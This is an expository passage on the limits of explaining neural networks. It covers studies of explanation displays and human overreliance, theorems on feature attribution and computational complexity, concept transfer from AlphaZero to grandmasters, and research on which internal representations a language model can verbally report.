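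The National Academies' expert committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a more encouraging experiment by Mercado and colleagues, who gave people working with an automated agent increasing amounts of information about it. When the display included the agent's reasoning, people's correct use of its advice rose by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. When the display also showed how uncertain the agent was, correct use rose by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. Bansal and colleagues did not find this improvement in recognising wrong advice.

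Part of the difference may come from the content of the display. A narrative that argues for a prediction gives people reasons to accept it, and those reasons can sound just as good when the prediction is wrong. An estimate of uncertainty can vary with the quality of the advice, so people can use it to judge when to be careful. In an earlier study, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions with such estimates than with the AI's prediction alone. Lukassen and colleagues similarly suggest warning readers about unusual input data before they see the narrative, so that fluent prose can't hide the problem.

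Time pressure may be another reason for the disappointing results. The National Academies committee believes that in fast-moving situations, people rely mainly on what a display shows them at that moment, and that explanations help mostly afterwards, by improving people's understanding for the next time. But time pressure can't be the only reason, because participants in Marusich and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked over each decision, and the explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

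Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from relying too much on written explanations. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study did so, much as people without special training did in other experiments. How easily someone can check an explanation may still matter. A doctor can look at the part of an X-ray that a heat map marks, but a participant who reads that a stranger's education suggests a high income can't find out what that stranger earns. These experiments used different tasks, displays and participants, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to expertise. To find out, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same cases and explanations, with and without a time limit.

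## What cannot be put into words or pictures?

Some of the displays described so far fail because of a poor method and might be fixed by a better one. But some things about a network may be impossible to display. A display may be too short to hold what the network contains, or it may not settle the question people want it to answer. People may also have no concept for what the network has learned.

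### A paragraph for 4,000 numbers

As an illustration, an activation of 4,000 numbers, stored with 4 bits each, can hold up to 16,000 bits. A 900-character English paragraph holds about 900 bits, assuming one bit per character because English is so predictable. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible activations and only about 2⁹⁰⁰ such paragraphs, so a vast number of different activations would have to share each paragraph.

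Longer texts help only up to a point. Eighteen paragraphs would be enough to describe one activation, but a model with 60 layers that reads 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 activations, so describing them all would take more than a million paragraphs.

A picture can hold all 16,000 bits. Someone could draw the activation as a grid of 4,000 squares in sixteen shades of grey, and anyone could read the exact numbers back from it. But the grid would be as useless to a loan applicant as a printout of the weights, because it holds more than a person can take in and understand.

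Real activations also contain less information than the maximum, because many combinations of numbers never occur. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. At one layer, its activations are lists of 16,384 numbers but span only about 8,000 dimensions, so roughly half of the numbers can be calculated from the others. The remaining numbers still contain far more information than a paragraph can hold.

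Language models allow a stronger reply, because an activation depends only on the model's weights and the text so far. If that text is 500 characters long, it holds about 500 bits, and anyone with the model could use it to recompute all 4,000 numbers in the activation. But a copy of the text doesn't explain what the model did with it. Counting bits can therefore show whether a display identifies an activation, but not whether it explains one. The same is true of measuring how much of an activation can be recovered from an NLA's text.

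An explanation needs to include only the facts that affected the decision. If three of the 300 facts about an applicant decided her case, there are about 4.5 million possible sets of three, but identifying the right one takes only about 22 bits, which fit in a short sentence. Even when every input matters, as in the parity problem, one sentence may be enough if the rule is simple.

This reply is weaker for an auditor looking for an unknown fault. The auditor doesn't know which part of the activation matters, so any summary might leave that part out.

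### Must a simpler account be wrong?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the worry about size into a theorem. It measures the complexity of a model *f* by *K*(*f*), the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as *f* for every input. This is called Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation is another function, *g*, that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret. The theorem states:

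if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

Here *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if *g* matched *f* on every input, the program for *g* would also compute *f*, so the shortest program for *f* could not be longer than the program for *g*.

The theorem supports Rudin's point that a surrogate simpler than the original must be wrong somewhere. But it guarantees only that at least one output is wrong, and that output could be for an input no real applicant will ever have. It also applies only to explanations that give an output for every possible input. It doesn't cover "We refused because you missed a payment", which explains a single decision.

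Program length is also a poor measure of how readable something is. The breast cancer forest with 61 leaves has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its exact copy with 2,279 leaves, because both give the same outputs. A network with billions of weights could have a very short program if it had learned parity. No general method can calculate *K*(*f*), so a lender can't use the theorem to find out how far its network could be simplified.

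Rao's stronger claim about random functions is false as stated. It implies that for almost any list of a million yes-or-no answers chosen by coin toss, every program even slightly shorter than the list gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. But a program of little more than 600,000 bits could store the first 600,000 answers and say "yes" to the rest. It would get about 800,000 right, an error of 20%. Rao's argument works for programs shorter than about 18% of the list's length. Trained networks are useful because their data are not random, so this result has little bearing on them.

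Explaining one case can take much less space than explaining the whole model. Suppose a lender's score can't change by more than 2 points when an applicant's income changes by up to €100. If an error of 2 points is acceptable, a single number describes the score throughout that range. Rao claims that descriptions stay short for larger ranges too, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store the different scores within the range.

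The size limit is therefore absolute only when a small display has to give a complete account of a complicated model. Someone with a particular question can often get a short, accurate answer, and can ask another question if it isn't enough.

### Two models with the same chart

A display can also be correct and still not answer the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether people can use an attribution chart to work out how a model's output would change if one input variable changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

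- **Completeness:** the bars add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the comparison group.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable gets the same bar as it would in a model that contained only that variable.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. To see the problem, consider two models that score applicants by income alone:

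| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| €1,900 | 45 | 55 |
| €2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| €2,100 | 55 | 45 |

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, and the people in the comparison group earn €1,000. Completeness requires the bar for income to be 50 − 40 = +10 in both models. If she earned another €100 a month, model A would give her 5 points more and model B 5 points fewer. Because the bar is the same in both models, she can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help.

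Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two ways the output might behave near a given case. Any rule for reading the chart, such as "a positive bar means that more income helps", must then satisfy

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it rules the behaviour out when the model doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models considered. A coin toss, which ignores the chart, has a sensitivity of ½ and a specificity of ½, which add up to 1.

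The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the variable can take a range of values around the applicant's, and that some of the comparison group lie outside the range she is asking about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in a chosen way near her and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. A model known to be a weighted sum does not, and for such a model the methods correctly show how the output changes.

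A worst-case result leaves open whether SHAP charts are better than guessing in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases from each data set, they changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict both whether raising or lowering the variable would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all.

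SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but those tests changed single pixels, and people usually want to know about larger parts of a picture.

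It may help if the chart scores groups of variables instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores for each variable can't represent even some very simple functions when the variables are correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups. For the lender who accepts anyone with savings or a guarantor, the chart could score the two as one group.

Gradients are also reliable if the change is small enough. For larger changes, the simplest solution is to run the model again. The lender can enter an income of €2,100 and see what happens to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray. If the output can't change too abruptly, this test would detect a response more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. However,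 the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The limit therefore applies to what people can infer from the chart alone. It disappears for many questions if they can try out changes on the model, although a refused applicant can do this only if the lender lets her.

### Questions that take too long to answer

Rerunning the model is quick for one change but not for every combination of changes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer four kinds of question about the decisions of models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

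| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* facts reverse the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do any *k* facts about this person guarantee it? | hard | fast | even harder |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would get a loan? | fast | hard | hard |

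All four questions are easy to answer with the lender's original points table. Removing the missed payment would reverse the decision. The missed payment also guarantees the refusal on its own, because none of the four combinations of the other conditions leads to a loan while it remains.

If a lender's network takes 300 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible applicants, too many to check. Testing every way to change up to three facts about an applicant takes about 4.5 million runs, which is manageable, but testing every way to change exactly ten takes more than 10¹⁸. The lender can easily confirm that a particular change would have led to a loan, but proving that no smaller change would have done so may be impractical.

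The table largely supports the common view that trees and weighted sums are easier to explain than neural networks, but it also shows that some questions are hard even for readable models. In a decision tree, the answers along an applicant's path always guarantee the decision, yet finding the smallest set of facts that does so is hard. For a weighted sum, counting applicants is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, like the lender's points, and hard only when they are large or very precise.

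Barceló and colleagues also show that, for networks whose weights have few digits, the question about the smallest change is harder to answer with 36 layers than with 6. The result depends on an assumption that mathematicians widely use but have not proved.

These results all concern the worst case. A particular network may have enough structure for a program to find the answer quickly, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people. Faster computers and better search methods can make exact answers practical for more networks, but if the field's usual assumptions are correct, no method will give fast, exact answers for every network.

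### Teaching chess without words

A short display may also fail because people lack the concept it needs to express. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which plays better than any human. They searched for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected.

Many directions can separate two sets of activations without representing anything useful. To filter them, the researchers selected chess positions that illustrated each candidate concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the training helped this weaker version choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates it examined. The researchers also discarded concepts that did not seem new to human chess.

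Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied more positions with AlphaZero's moves, and then chose moves in positions they had not seen before. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, although at least one concept did not get across.

The study had only four players, so it can't show how well the method would work in general. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with unusual positions, because all the players went through the same phases. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) is still right that the result is encouraging for "machine-guided discovery and teaching". The researchers did not know the concepts in advance and taught them with examples instead of verbal definitions, so a person can learn something from a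 network before anyone has put it into words.

The teaching test makes it hard to say how often this would work. Most of the rejected directions may have been meaningless, but some may have been real concepts that these examples could not teach. The grandmasters were also experts, so they could recognise patterns a beginner would miss. A loan applicant could hardly study dozens of past decisions in the same way to understand why she was refused.

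### New words for machine concepts

If examples can teach a concept, people can also name it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for the concepts that machines use. Chess players already do this for human concepts. For example, "fork" means an attack on two pieces at once, and a player who knows the word doesn't need the longer description.

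A new word can make a display shorter, but readers have to learn it first, and new terms slowed people down most in the study by Lage and colleagues. Learning the word may be worthwhile for an auditor who checks the same model every week, but not for someone who wants to understand a single decision.

A name can also be wrong, like the first label researchers gave one of Claude's addition features, and a new word could hide the same kind of mistake. Researchers could test the word by showing people new cases, asking whether it applies, and comparing their answers with the feature's activity. If they match, people have at least learned when to use the word. Researchers would still need to intervene on the feature to learn what it does.

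People can learn new concepts from examples and then name them, so missing vocabulary is not an absolute limit. But nobody knows what share of a network's concepts people could learn, or how long learning them would take.

### What a model is ready to say

Even when a word exists, a model may not be able to use it to report on its own processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinct set of internal representations that a language model can report, and compares it to the "global workspace", a proposed brain system that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

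The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built a tool called the Jacobian lens to find this set. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures how activations affect the model's later outputs on average across many contexts. The results show which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the reportable representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is informed but not fully independent, because they discussed the work with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

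If the finding holds up, a model's own account may leave out processing that affects its answer, even if the model has no reason to hide anything. That would fit the earlier example in which Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes but described carrying the 1. Rewarding a model for honest reports might then not reveal everything that matters, because the model may be unable to report some of the relevant processing.

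The boundary may be less sharp than the word "workspace" suggests, because an average can hide effects that depend on context. If a representation makes a word more likely in half of the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it may matter in all of them. Some representations outside the set might therefore still influence what the model says in particular situations.

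Someone else may be able to describe processing that a model can't report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such processing to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing. People normally can't observe this activity in themselves, but physiologists can study it and explain it in words. Similarly, researchers traced both of Claude's routes for addition from outside and described them in plain English. Some other processes may have no short, accurate description, but a model's failure to report them doesn't show that.
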